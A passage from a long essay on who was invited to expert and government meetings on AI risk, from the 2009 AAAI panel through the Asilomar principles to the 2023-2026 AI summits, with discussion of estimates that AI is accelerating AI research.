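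He put loss of control on the list of topics, though he seems to have remained doubtful about it. He expected the harm from delays in using AI, for example in hospitals, to keep outweighing the concerns some people had raised. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote. The advantage of the Stanford design is that later panels can revise his judgement if it was wrong.

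### AI that helps to build AI

In November 2026 there was much better evidence on one part of the question. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had spent about eleven weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought this was mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

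Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If AI speeds up only the work on methods, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done. Cotra guesses that the figure is about ten times, because good ideas become harder to find.

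Others think METR gave AI too much credit for the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster will also buy more computing power for their experiments. He counts that computing power separately and puts AI's share of the speed-up below half, compared with METR's 80%. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help competitors.

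By any of these estimates, AI is now speeding up the development of AI, which is the first step in Good's argument. An explosion would also require the gains to compound. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this, but reported that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. Horvitz and Selman gave no dates or probabilities, so their scepticism is hard to prove wrong. Their "comfort" is now harder to defend than their scepticism. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

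### Would other guests have changed the conclusion?

The panel already included McAllester, who took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously and led the subgroup that discussed it. According to press reports that Alexander quotes, he thought machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves, possibly within a couple of decades, and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He said afterwards that many members had supported the report's wording, but that he would not dismiss the possibility himself. If the panel had included a few more people who shared his view, the report would probably have referred to them only as "some panelists". The interim report contains no signed dissent like the one Andrew Lewis wrote in 1975.

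Selman's account also suggests that results changed researchers' minds more than arguments did. In 2009, Omohundro or Yudkowsky could have explained why a very capable machine might be dangerous, but neither could have shown that one was coming soon. A different set of AI researchers might have changed the panel's view of timing more than adding outsiders would have. The panel had few specialists in neural networks, which were about to transform the field, though even those specialists might not have foreseen how quickly the technique would improve.

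A larger sample of AI researchers might have sounded less comfortable. Alexander cites a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom in which AI researchers, on average, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Most expected machines far beyond human ability within thirty years of that. But people who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to reply, and the survey came after the change of mood that Selman describes, so it is weak evidence of what researchers would have answered in 2009.

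The discussion changed some minds. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that he had arrived very optimistic, thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and had left wanting to speak out about how much personal data companies and others were collecting. If a weekend with other computer scientists could change his view, ethicists and lawyers might well have raised further problems that the members had not considered, though they would have had less to offer on whether an intelligence explosion was likely.

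Critics could most easily have improved the interim report's recommendation to reassure the public, because they would have first asked why the public should be reassured. Some got the chance to respond in 2012, three years after the report was made public. *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, reprinted it that year in a section headed "Skepticism", followed by two-page replies from Vinge and Itamar Arel, an AI researcher who had written about the threat from advanced AI.

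## AI researchers, companies and philosophers agree on 23 principles, 2015 to 2017

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a private conference on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Its guests included several people who had not been on AAAI's 2009 panel, among them Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson, Shane Legg and Wendell Wallach, who had complained that the panel had nobody from machine ethics. Two years later the institute held a larger conference at Asilomar, where the guests approved 23 principles for AI.

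AAAI was the field's professional society, while the institute was new and had no members to represent. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped build Skype, had founded it with three others in 2014. The institute's standing among AI researchers therefore depended a good deal on who accepted its invitations.

### A letter and ten million dollars

The organisers of the 2015 conference wanted to identify research that would help people benefit from AI and avoid its pitfalls. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), funding and organisational support came from Tallinn, the institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research group that Tallinn had also co-founded. The eleven-member organising committee included Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel, and all three founders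 of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier.

The organisers kept the press out. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, they did not make the conference public until it was over. They invoked the Chatham House Rule and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission, but then published a group photograph with the names of 79 people, which a strict reading of the rule forbids. This helped outsiders, who could at least see which companies and disciplines had taken part.

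An open letter issued after the conference asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. More than 70 people signed it within a week, including Horvitz, the DeepMind founders and Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Elon Musk, who had spoken in Puerto Rico, soon funded a $10 million research programme run by the institute, according to AAAS's *The Future of AI* (2016), the summary of a talk at a science conference. Few expert meetings get such a quick response, but the letter asked only for more research, which required no sacrifice from the signatories and brought some of them grants.

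### The guests of 2017

Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, describes five days at Asilomar, with a workshop for recipients of these grants followed by the next conference, which lasted two and a half days and ended on 8 January. The 25 people who spoke at the workshop as grant winners are all on the conference's attendance list and make up about one in six of the guests. Three of them, Russell, Selman and Francesca Rossi, were also among the seven organisers.

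All seven organisers had served on the 2015 committee. The sponsors were Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, and the MIT-based Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. The three individual sponsors and the heads of the two organisations attended.

In its accounts of the two conferences, the institute does not explain how it chose the guests. Conn mentions only AI researchers and "thought leaders in economics, law, ethics, and philosophy". The names suggest that the organisers relied heavily on people they already knew, such as grant holders, sponsors and guests from 2015. Eight members of the 2009 panel came, but David McAllester, who had taken the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, did not.

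The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) contains 149 biographies. The table counts each person once, under the first current post listed in their biography. University research centres count as universities, and OpenAI has its own row because it was then a non-profit that built AI systems.

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University | 68 | 46% |
| Company or investor | 44 | 30% |
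| Non-profit | 24 | 16% |
| OpenAI | 5 | 3% |
| Government or United Nations | 3 | 2% |
| None, or none given | 5 | 3% |

Google and DeepMind together supplied 18 people, more than any other employer. The table understates commercial ties, because some of the academics also had business interests. Jürgen Schmidhuber, for example, counts as an academic, but he was also president of a company trying to build general-purpose AI.

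Few participants came from civil society. They included Anthony Romero, who ran the American Civil Liberties Union, and Stephen Goose, who directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch. Nobody came from a trade union or a consumer group. About 100 of the 149 participants worked for American employers and 30 for British ones. Baidu, where Andrew Ng worked, was the only Chinese employer, and nobody had an employer in Africa, South America or India.

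By a rough count, half the guests worked in AI or another part of computing. The others included about ten philosophers, half a dozen lawyers, five physicists and three or four economists, as well as executives, investors and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The mix was much wider than in 2009, when nearly everyone was a computer scientist, and much more commercial than in 1975.

Probably about 160 people attended the conference. Conn lists 156 by name and marks one more face in the group photograph with a question mark. Her list leaves out Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Rao Kambhampati, then president of AAAI, although both were on the programme. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), the most detailed academic critique of the principles, wrongly puts the attendance at "over 1000". Blue and Hogan may have confused the guests with the people who signed the principles afterwards,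 who numbered more than 1,500 by the end of January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The error makes the conference look more open than it was, since a thousand guests would have been a sizeable part of the field at the time.

### From a long list to 23 principles

The conference's stated purpose was to find "the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers read earlier reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, made a long list of opinions about how to manage the technology, and combined the overlapping ones into a draft set of principles. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the draft substantially.

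At Asilomar the attendees discussed the revised list in small groups. They proposed several new principles, reworded others, and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

The guests in 2017 had more time to influence the wording than the biologists in 1975, who first saw their statement on the morning they voted on it. The decision rule was also clearer than in 1975 or 2009.

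But the institute's account omits the result for each principle and the number of people who answered the final survey. If 100 of 160 guests had answered, 90 votes, or 56% of the guests, would have been enough for a principle to pass. The account also omits the versions that failed, which would show where the specialists disagreed.

### What the principles cover

The Future of Life Institute sorts the principles into three groups: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. A typical principle from the first group reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The second group covers safety, privacy, human control and the sharing of wealth, among other things, and ends with "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." The third group is about AI that might match or surpass people,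 and includes a demand for "strict safety and control measures" on systems that improve or copy themselves.

Seven of the 23 principles are about very capable or highly autonomous AI, more than any other subject has. They are the five longer-term principles and two others that are explicitly about such systems, one on aligning AI with human values and one on protecting social institutions. Two principles cover privacy, two cover sharing the benefits of AI, two cover explaining what an AI system has done, and one covers weapons. Unemployment appears only in a list of research questions. No principle mentions discrimination or the environment, although "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity" could be read to cover discrimination.

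A norm has to specify who must do what, and few of the principles do. The one on corner-cutting comes fairly close, because it has an actor and something like a behaviour, but nobody could say what counts as cutting a corner. The biologists of 1975, by contrast, specified air locks and showers. The organisers gave a fair description of the principles in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), calling them "aspirational goals" and material for discussion.

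The 90% threshold is probably one reason the principles are vague. If a draft principle had required companies to let outsiders test a system before release, some guests would have had a reason to vote against it, and 17 opponents out of 160 would have been enough to remove it.

### What a 90% vote can show

A principle can pass a 90% threshold even if a large part of the field rejects it. Suppose that 10,000 people work on AI, and that 7,000 accept a principle and 3,000 reject it. In a vote of the whole field, it would get 70% and fail. But if a convenor invites 140 of the supporters (2%) and 15 of the objectors (0.5%), the principle gets 140 of 155 votes, slightly more than 90%, and passes, though one more objector would have made it fail.

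Let *q* be the share of the field that rejects a principle, and let *r* be an objector's chance of attending the meeting divided by a supporter's chance. The share of attendees who support the principle is then (1 − *q*) / (1 − *q* + *rq*). When *q* is 0.3, this share reaches 0.9 at *r* = 0.07/0.27, or about 0.26. So a principle that 30% of the field rejects still passes with 90% support when objectors are about a quarter as likely to attend as supporters.

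| Share of the field that rejects the principle | Highest *r* at which it still passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.11 |

Sceptics can be underrepresented at a meeting even if the organisers screen nobody out. A researcher who thinks talk of superintelligence is silly may be half as likely as others to know the organisers, and half as likely to give up a weekend for the subject if invited. Together, these would make him a quarter as likely to attend.

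Nobody knows the real ratio for 2017, and it would have differed between principles. Some of the 23 would surely have passed in any group of AI researchers. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, asked about the principle that AI should be safe, "Who can object to the safety one?" The guest list matters more for the principles on superintelligence, because researchers' opinions on that subject varied widely and the organisation that convened the meeting worried about it.

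The vote is also weak evidence of support for the list as a whole, because 90% support for each principle does not mean that 90% of the voters supported all of them. With 160 voters, up to 16 could reject each principle without removing it. Over 23 principles, that allows 368 rejections, enough for every voter to have rejected two, though the real number was probably much lower.

The vote does show that people with different employers and interests could accept the same wording. Each principle needed 90% support, so any group with more than a tenth of the votes could block one by voting together. About 12% of the guests came from Google and DeepMind, and academics could have blocked any principle. There is no sign that anyone organised such a bloc, but no large group at the meeting can have strongly objected to any of the 23 principles.

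### Guests who signed with reservations

Some supporters of the principles disagreed with what they seemed to imply. One principle is to avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the institute that he agreed with it, as any scientist would, but was bothered because he thought it hinted that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and about terrorists using AI to kill people. A survey that records only whether guests support each principle would count him the same as someone who thinks superhuman AI is the most important problem in the world.

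Lin described more general doubts in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017). He signed because he saw the list as a useful merger of the many sets of principles that other groups had published. But he questioned the word "beneficial", since most policies that benefit many people hurt somebody, and he thought engineers were too inclined to treat ethics as adding up gains and losses. The organisers were looking for a shared vision, but Lin also said that "there is no AI community", because programmers, roboticists and statisticians share no training, licence or professional code.

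He was also uneasy about the principle that planning for AI's risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Lin imagined a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. If it would kill everyone alive in 2017, about 7.5 billion people, the expected toll is 75 deaths, about as many as occur on the world's roads in half an hour. Someone who also counts a trillion people who might otherwise live in the future would put the expected toll at about 10,000. Two guests could therefore both vote for the principle and disagree widely about how much to spend.

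Selman was more enthusiastic. In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), he recalled lunchtime discussions where people responded to most of the principles with "well of course this sounds good". He thought researchers should speak up because the person who writes a program is often the only one who knows what is in it. But he saw many of the principles, such as those on privacy and weapons, as a way to get other people talking, and he said that policymakers and the public would ultimately have to decide.

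### A principle nobody adopted

Bill Hibbard, who writes about the safety and ethics of AI, was a guest in Puerto Rico but was not invited to Asilomar. He refused to sign the principles because they did not call for transparency about what each advanced AI system is for and how it works. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, argues that the public cannot tell how advanced AI is affecting them unless everyone has this information. The two principles on transparency cover only systems that have caused harm and systems that help to decide court cases.

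He worried most about persuasion. Many internet services are free because advertisers and political campaigns pay to influence the users, and he expected this business model to continue once people had talking machines as constant companions. A machine could then steer its users' opinions without appearing to fail, so the existing principles would not require an explanation.

Hibbard considers the objection that openness would help people who want to build dangerous AI. He replies that they would still lack the necessary data, and that governments could detect them trying to collect it. This reply is unconvincing if openness includes publishing the trained model, since anyone with a copy can run it without collecting data. His case is stronger for disclosing an AI's purpose than for disclosing how it achieves that purpose. For example, a company could disclose that its chatbot earns money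 by recommending products without telling a terrorist anything useful.

He thought that he, or either of two people who had worked with him on an earlier article about transparency, could have argued for such a principle if the institute had invited them. They might well have got it discussed, because the small groups did add new principles. But it would have needed 90% support in the final survey, and nearly a third of the guests came from companies and investment firms, many of which had trade secrets to protect. A weaker version, perhaps about purpose alone, might have passed.

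### The public and the far future

Blue and Hogan make three broader complaints. The first is that members of the public could read the principles after the conference but could not influence the agenda or the text, even though AI already affected them and harmed disadvantaged groups most.

The Future of Life Institute's replies are only partly convincing. It argues that meetings of experts from universities and companies "can significantly improve common understanding". That may be true, but it defends the meetings by their results, and the complaint is about who takes part. The institute also let anyone sign the principles, and has counted 5,720 signatures. An older tally on the same page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people, so about two-thirds of the signatories then came from outside the field. But people who disagreed could only decline to sign, so the total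 cannot show what share of the public, or of researchers, supported the list. The institute also opened a moderated online discussion, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, after the guests had settled the wording.

Blue and Hogan also object to the choice of experts, saying that leading critics of AI's existing harms were "conspicuously absent". They list six scholars and the Distributed AI Research Institute. One of the six, Meredith Whittaker, who then worked at Google, did attend. Her biography and her name under the group photograph are on the Future of Life Institute's website. The Distributed AI Research Institute could not have attended, because Timnit Gebru founded it in 2021. The other five scholars, including Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, were absent, as Blue and Hogan say, though some of them did their best-known work after 2017.

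The organisers did know about research on such harms. Kate Crawford, who studied discrimination by data systems and had recently co-chaired a White House symposium on AI's near-term effects, spoke on a panel about law. The final list still did not explicitly mention discrimination. Someone may have proposed a principle on it that fell short of 90% support, in which case the decision rule was at fault. It may also be that nobody proposed one, in which case a few more guests like Crawford might have helped.

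Their second complaint is that the institute used the conference to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. They argue that this draws attention away from the people AI is already harming and from the companies responsible. The guest list partly supports their complaint. Of the 24 guests from non-profits, 15 worked for the institute, for MIRI, or for groups in or close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many longtermists come from this movement. Another seven guests came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. These 22 people made up about 15% of the guests, a much larger share than such groups had among AI researchers generally.

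The programme gives less support to Blue and Hogan's description of the conference. They write that it concentrated on existential risks and "doomsday speculations", but only two of its five half-day sessions were about human-level AI or superintelligence. The others dealt mainly with jobs, economics, law and ethics. They also say much of the discussion was about "ways to circumvent regulation". The session they quote was about how to make laws and treaties fairer and help them keep pace with AI, which sounds more like a request for regulation.

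People can also worry about very capable AI without being longtermists. Anyone who thinks it might arrive within decades has reason to worry about people who are already alive. In 2017 AI that improves itself could be listed under "longer-term issues", but by late 2026, according to METR's estimate, AI was already speeding up the development of AI at Anthropic. Blue and Hogan's point about neglected harms is more persuasive. The statement could have addressed both kinds of danger, but it included seven principles about highly advanced systems and none about an algorithm that treats black and white defendants differently.

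### Companies in the room

The third complaint is that the conference strengthened the industry's control over how governments regulate AI. Blue and Hogan contrast the publicly funded scientists of 1975 with the wealthy people and technology companies behind the 2017 meeting, and quote Berg's warning about fields that company scientists dominate. Counting OpenAI, a third of the guests worked for AI developers, technology investors or other businesses. Three of the seven organisers had posts at Microsoft, Google and IBM.

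But a principle against cutting corners on safety is of little use unless the people who might cut them accept it. Hassabis, Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei all attended the conference, and by 2026 they ran four of the companies competing to build the most powerful AI. An academic conference without them might have written a stricter text, but they could have ignored it more easily.

The principles' main weakness was that they did not require any company to delay a product, open its laboratory or accept an inspector. In 2017 the largest laboratories paid for their own research, so no outside funder had the power over them that the NIH had over biologists in 1975.

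### Resolutions and a pause letter

Even critics such as Blue and Hogan write that the principles helped set the agenda for the many statements on AI ethics that followed. The principles mostly influenced other such statements, though, and it is hard to find a rule that a regulator or funder took from the list.

Politicians in California came closest. TechTarget's entry on the principles reports that the state endorsed them in 2018. In 2023 the state legislature received another resolution, ACR 96, and its text on the legislation-tracking site LegiScan includes all 23 principles in full. ACR 96 is an Assembly Concurrent Resolution, which lets legislators express an opinion but does not create a law, so unlike the Cambridge ordinance of 1977, it gave nobody the power to fine a company.

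In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter quoted one of the institute's central principles, that people should plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources". Six years after the principles were agreed, the institute complained that this was not happening.

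More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company stopped training in response. Most of the people who signed in 2023 were not training large models themselves, whereas the biologists who asked for a moratorium in 1974 would have had to stop their own work. A company that paused alone would also have fallen behind its competitors.

Blue and Hogan write that Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues quickly replied, accusing the institute of exaggerating what AI could do and diverting attention from the companies' responsibility. Blue and Hogan themselves object to a line about giving society "a chance to adapt", because it treats the public as people who must adjust to decisions others have made. Their objection to the wording is fair, but a pause would also have given legislators and the public more time to influence those decisions.

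The institute has since asked for more public involvement. In September 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". More than 106,000 people have signed it. In 2026 the institute held a public assembly of its own.

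## Governments and companies choose who attends, 2023 to 2026

Nobody was obliged to answer the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. Within six months, politicians were calling their own meetings, and company leaders find a government's invitation harder to turn down. Politicians choose guests for different reasons than scientists do. Leaving out a country can offend its government, and a large company can more easily ignore the result of a meeting it wasn't invited to.

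### The Senate's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, held the first of nine "AI Insight Forums" on 13 September 2023. He invited all 100 senators and 22 outside guests, and kept out the press and the public. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates, as well as the leaders of three trade unions and several civil rights campaigners. Senators could submit questions only in writing. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, stayed away and compared the event to a cocktail party for big technology companies.

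Schumer asked the guests whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised their hands. The question was too vague to divide them, since guests who wanted a licensing agency and those who wanted a few technical standards could both say yes. Over the nine forums, Schumer and three colleagues heard from more than 150 people. Their roadmap of May 2024 left it to the Senate's committees to write laws and required nothing of any company. Union representatives attended, but the meetings made very few decisions that they could have influenced.

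### A hundred seats at Bletchley Park

The British government planned an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November 2023. The first announcement, Bletchley Park's *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November*, lists governments, leading AI companies and research experts as guests. An introduction that the UK government (2023) published in September and updated in October also lists civil society groups.

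Matt Clifford, an investor who helped to plan the AI Safety Summit, said in early October 2023 that the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting. He expected attendees to be split roughly between cabinet ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

The government published its list of participants the day before the summit opened. The list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 120 bodies besides the host:

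| Type of body | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 38% | Royal Society, AI Now Institute, Stanford University |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | 33% | OpenAI, Tencent, Hugging Face |
| Foreign governments | 27 | 23% | China, Kenya, United States |
| International organisations | 7 | 6% | United Nations, OECD |

The 120 organisations shared about 100 planned places, so few can have sent more than one or two people. The government named the organisations but not their representatives, so readers cannot tell whether a university sent a computer scientist or a lawyer. The Future of Life Institute was more open in 2017, when it published a biography of nearly every guest.

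Roughly sorted, the 46 members of the largest category included 18 universities or their institutes and eight academies or other research bodies. Seven members worked on catastrophic and long-term risks or funded such work, among them the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Another six dealt mainly with rights or with harm that AI was already causing. They included the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini, whose absence from the 2017 conference Blue and Hogan had noted. The organisers therefore invited at least some critics of existing AI systems.

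The guests also came from more countries than in 2017, and the governments of Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda took part. The companies were less varied, with half of the 40 industry bodies headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

The list included Musk's new company, xAI, but no trade union or consumer association. The Irish News (2023) reported that Musk would stream a conversation with Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, after the summit.

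### The invitation to China

Sunak's most disputed choice was to invite China. Liz Truss, his predecessor, publicly asked him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak replied that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. The list included five Chinese bodies: the government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

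China signed the summit's main text, the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, to discuss testing new models before release. The group's arrangement was voluntary, but it was more practical than anything in the declaration and came closest to affecting what companies did. Chinese developers had no part in it. By holding both meetings at one summit, the British government could announce that rivals had agreed on the danger while keeping the details of testing among its allies, which was probably the most it could get in 2023.

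### Frontier AI and the unions' letter

The organisers limited the scope to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and to the risks that people would misuse these models, for example to make a biological weapon, or lose control of them. The government accepted that AI also raised problems of bias, misinformation and lost jobs, but thought existing national and international processes were better suited to address them.

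A two-day meeting can cover only a few topics, and few governments had discussed the dangers of frontier AI together before. But the focus on frontier AI also affected who counted as an expert. Only a few companies were building frontier models, so the people who knew most about them worked for the businesses that future rules would restrict. People rejected by a program that ranks job applicants had no obvious claim to a seat, because such a program is not frontier AI.

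On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International and the main American union federation. They called the summit a closed-door event that had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also objected that the summit concentrated on remote dangers while algorithms were already getting people fired and profiling loan applicants by postcode.

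The government answered that it had invited civil society as well as governments, companies and academics, and that this was the right mix. It also listed events it had held before the summit, including a question-and-answer session on LinkedIn.

The guest list partly supports this answer, since several guests studied the problems the letter described. But the AI Now Institute, for instance, researches and writes about workers, whereas the TUC speaks for unions with more than five million members, who can replace their leaders. In the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's terms, the researchers contribute to output legitimacy by helping to make decisions effective, and the unions contribute to input legitimacy by giving the people affected a say. The government had invited some researchers and treated them as if they also represented workers.

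It is less clear how much the unions lost by staying outside the summit. Officials had settled the declaration before the guests arrived, and only governments signed it, so neither the Royal Society nor OpenAI had a vote on the text. The unions missed the discussions and the chance to talk to ministers. Attending would not have changed the summit's scope, which the government had announced weeks earlier. Connected by Data instead ran a panel of lay people alongside the summit.

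The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and also mentions bias, privacy and human rights. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government pointed out that the 28 signatories represented a majority of the world's population. This is a weak claim to input legitimacy, because some of those governments do not face competitive elections, and it is hard to think of one whose voters had been asked about frontier AI.

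The summit led to more action than the 2017 principles did. Britain set up a publicly funded AI Safety Institute to test models, the United States announced its own, and the governments commissioned an international scientific report. The summit's convenors controlled budgets, which the Future of Life Institute did not, and could carry out some of what they had agreed without anyone else's approval.

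### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Three more summits followed, each with a different host and a different name for its purpose:

| Summit | Who took part | What the main text stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 governments and 93 other bodies | Serious harm from frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU, a wider meeting of ministers, and large AI companies | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
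| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 people from about 100 countries | Access to AI, jobs and energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Heads of state, ministers and business leaders, with a public exhibition | Security, voluntary measures by industry, and innovation |

The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises of the four. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. These promises have the form of a norm, since they specify who must do what. But each company would set its own limits, and nobody could penalise it for setting them too high.

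The French government made work one of five official themes in Paris, and union leaders took part, so the TUC's complaint about Bletchley applied less there. But the final statement does not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm, and Britain and the United States refused to sign it. Britain said the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

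India, the first developing country to host one of these summits, called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. According to MeriTalk, the summit's declaration shifted the emphasis from Bletchley's to "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that help innovation. That emphasis was close to the American position. In a speech described in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI and promoted American exports.

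### Did more guests mean less attention to catastrophe?

Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the summits grew and their texts covered catastrophic risk less. Someone who cares mostly about that risk might conclude that organisers should keep the guest list short. Growth could plausibly have caused the change, because five themes have to share the same two days and a text that sixty governments can sign tends to leave out whatever any of them dislikes.

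The order of events does not fit this explanation well. The hosts in Seoul had already put innovation and inclusivity beside safety, although fewer countries took part at the leaders' level than at Bletchley. The Seoul ministers' statement, supported by 27 countries and the EU, still committed its signatories to work on thresholds for severe risks. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among its supporters, so including more countries, and poorer ones, was evidently compatible with taking these risks seriously.

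The United States, not the newcomers, objected most loudly to talking about safety in Paris. It had been at Bletchley but had since elected a different president. Britain, another original participant, thought the Paris text included too little about security. Britain had lost its influence on the summits but was still interested in serious dangers such as weapons and cyber attacks. Three days after the Paris summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on those dangers.

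Hosts also fix the agenda before they send most of the invitations. France wanted to discuss jobs and investment, so it made sense to invite unions and investors. In this case, the agenda shaped the guest list more than the reverse. A host could have invited unions and still kept a session on catastrophic risk. Four summits are too few to rule out that new guests displaced some discussion of that risk, but the priorities of the hosts and of the American government explain most of the change.

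### What 1,100 employees could stop

The next call for restraint came in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies asked for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development if the risks outpaced human oversight. In *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, Hsiao (2026) sees this as part of a wider shift from voluntary commitments towards formal governance. The statement required no conference or guest list, but it represented only people working in the industry, who were asking governments to make a decision that would affect everyone else.

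The biologists who signed the moratorium letter of 1974 could stop the work themselves, since several of them ran laboratories and were planning the experiments. Few of the signatories in 2026 had that control. If an engineer refuses to work on a training run, the company, which owns the computers and the model, can give the job to somebody else. Executives can do more, but most of them answer to a chief executive, a board and investors. So the signatories asked for a mechanism that could slow the work instead of announcing a halt, which was reasonable given how little control they had.

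Employees might have achieved more by acting together. A laboratory that lost several hundred researchers in one week would slow down, at least for a while. That power is probably shrinking, because AI now does part of the research, as METR found at Anthropic in the autumn. Employees can also draw attention by speaking out. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the threat to humanity, and within days the leaders of rival companies were calling for a slowdown.

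### The leaders' agreement of September 2026

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman of OpenAI, Musk and others all said AI development needed to slow down. They said so separately, in essays and on social media. They did not meet or issue a joint text, so there was no negotiated agreement for anyone to break.

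These men, unlike most of the employees, could have acted on their own words. The report notes that the leading companies could in theory slow their models' progress at any time. Each had reasons not to go first. Competition had driven much of the progress, Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for very large share sales, though OpenAI had postponed its own for the year, and the White House did not want to lose its lead over China. The biologists of 1974 also had rivals, but they lost some publications, rather than a company, by delaying for seven months.

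Amodei and Altman also meant different things by "slow down". Amodei wanted the American government to help companies coordinate on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Altman welcomed federal standards but said his company did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting on safety.

Amodei also ranked possible agreements with countries such as China by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared system for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. However, the speed of research inside a company is much harder for outside inspectors to measure than the number of missiles.

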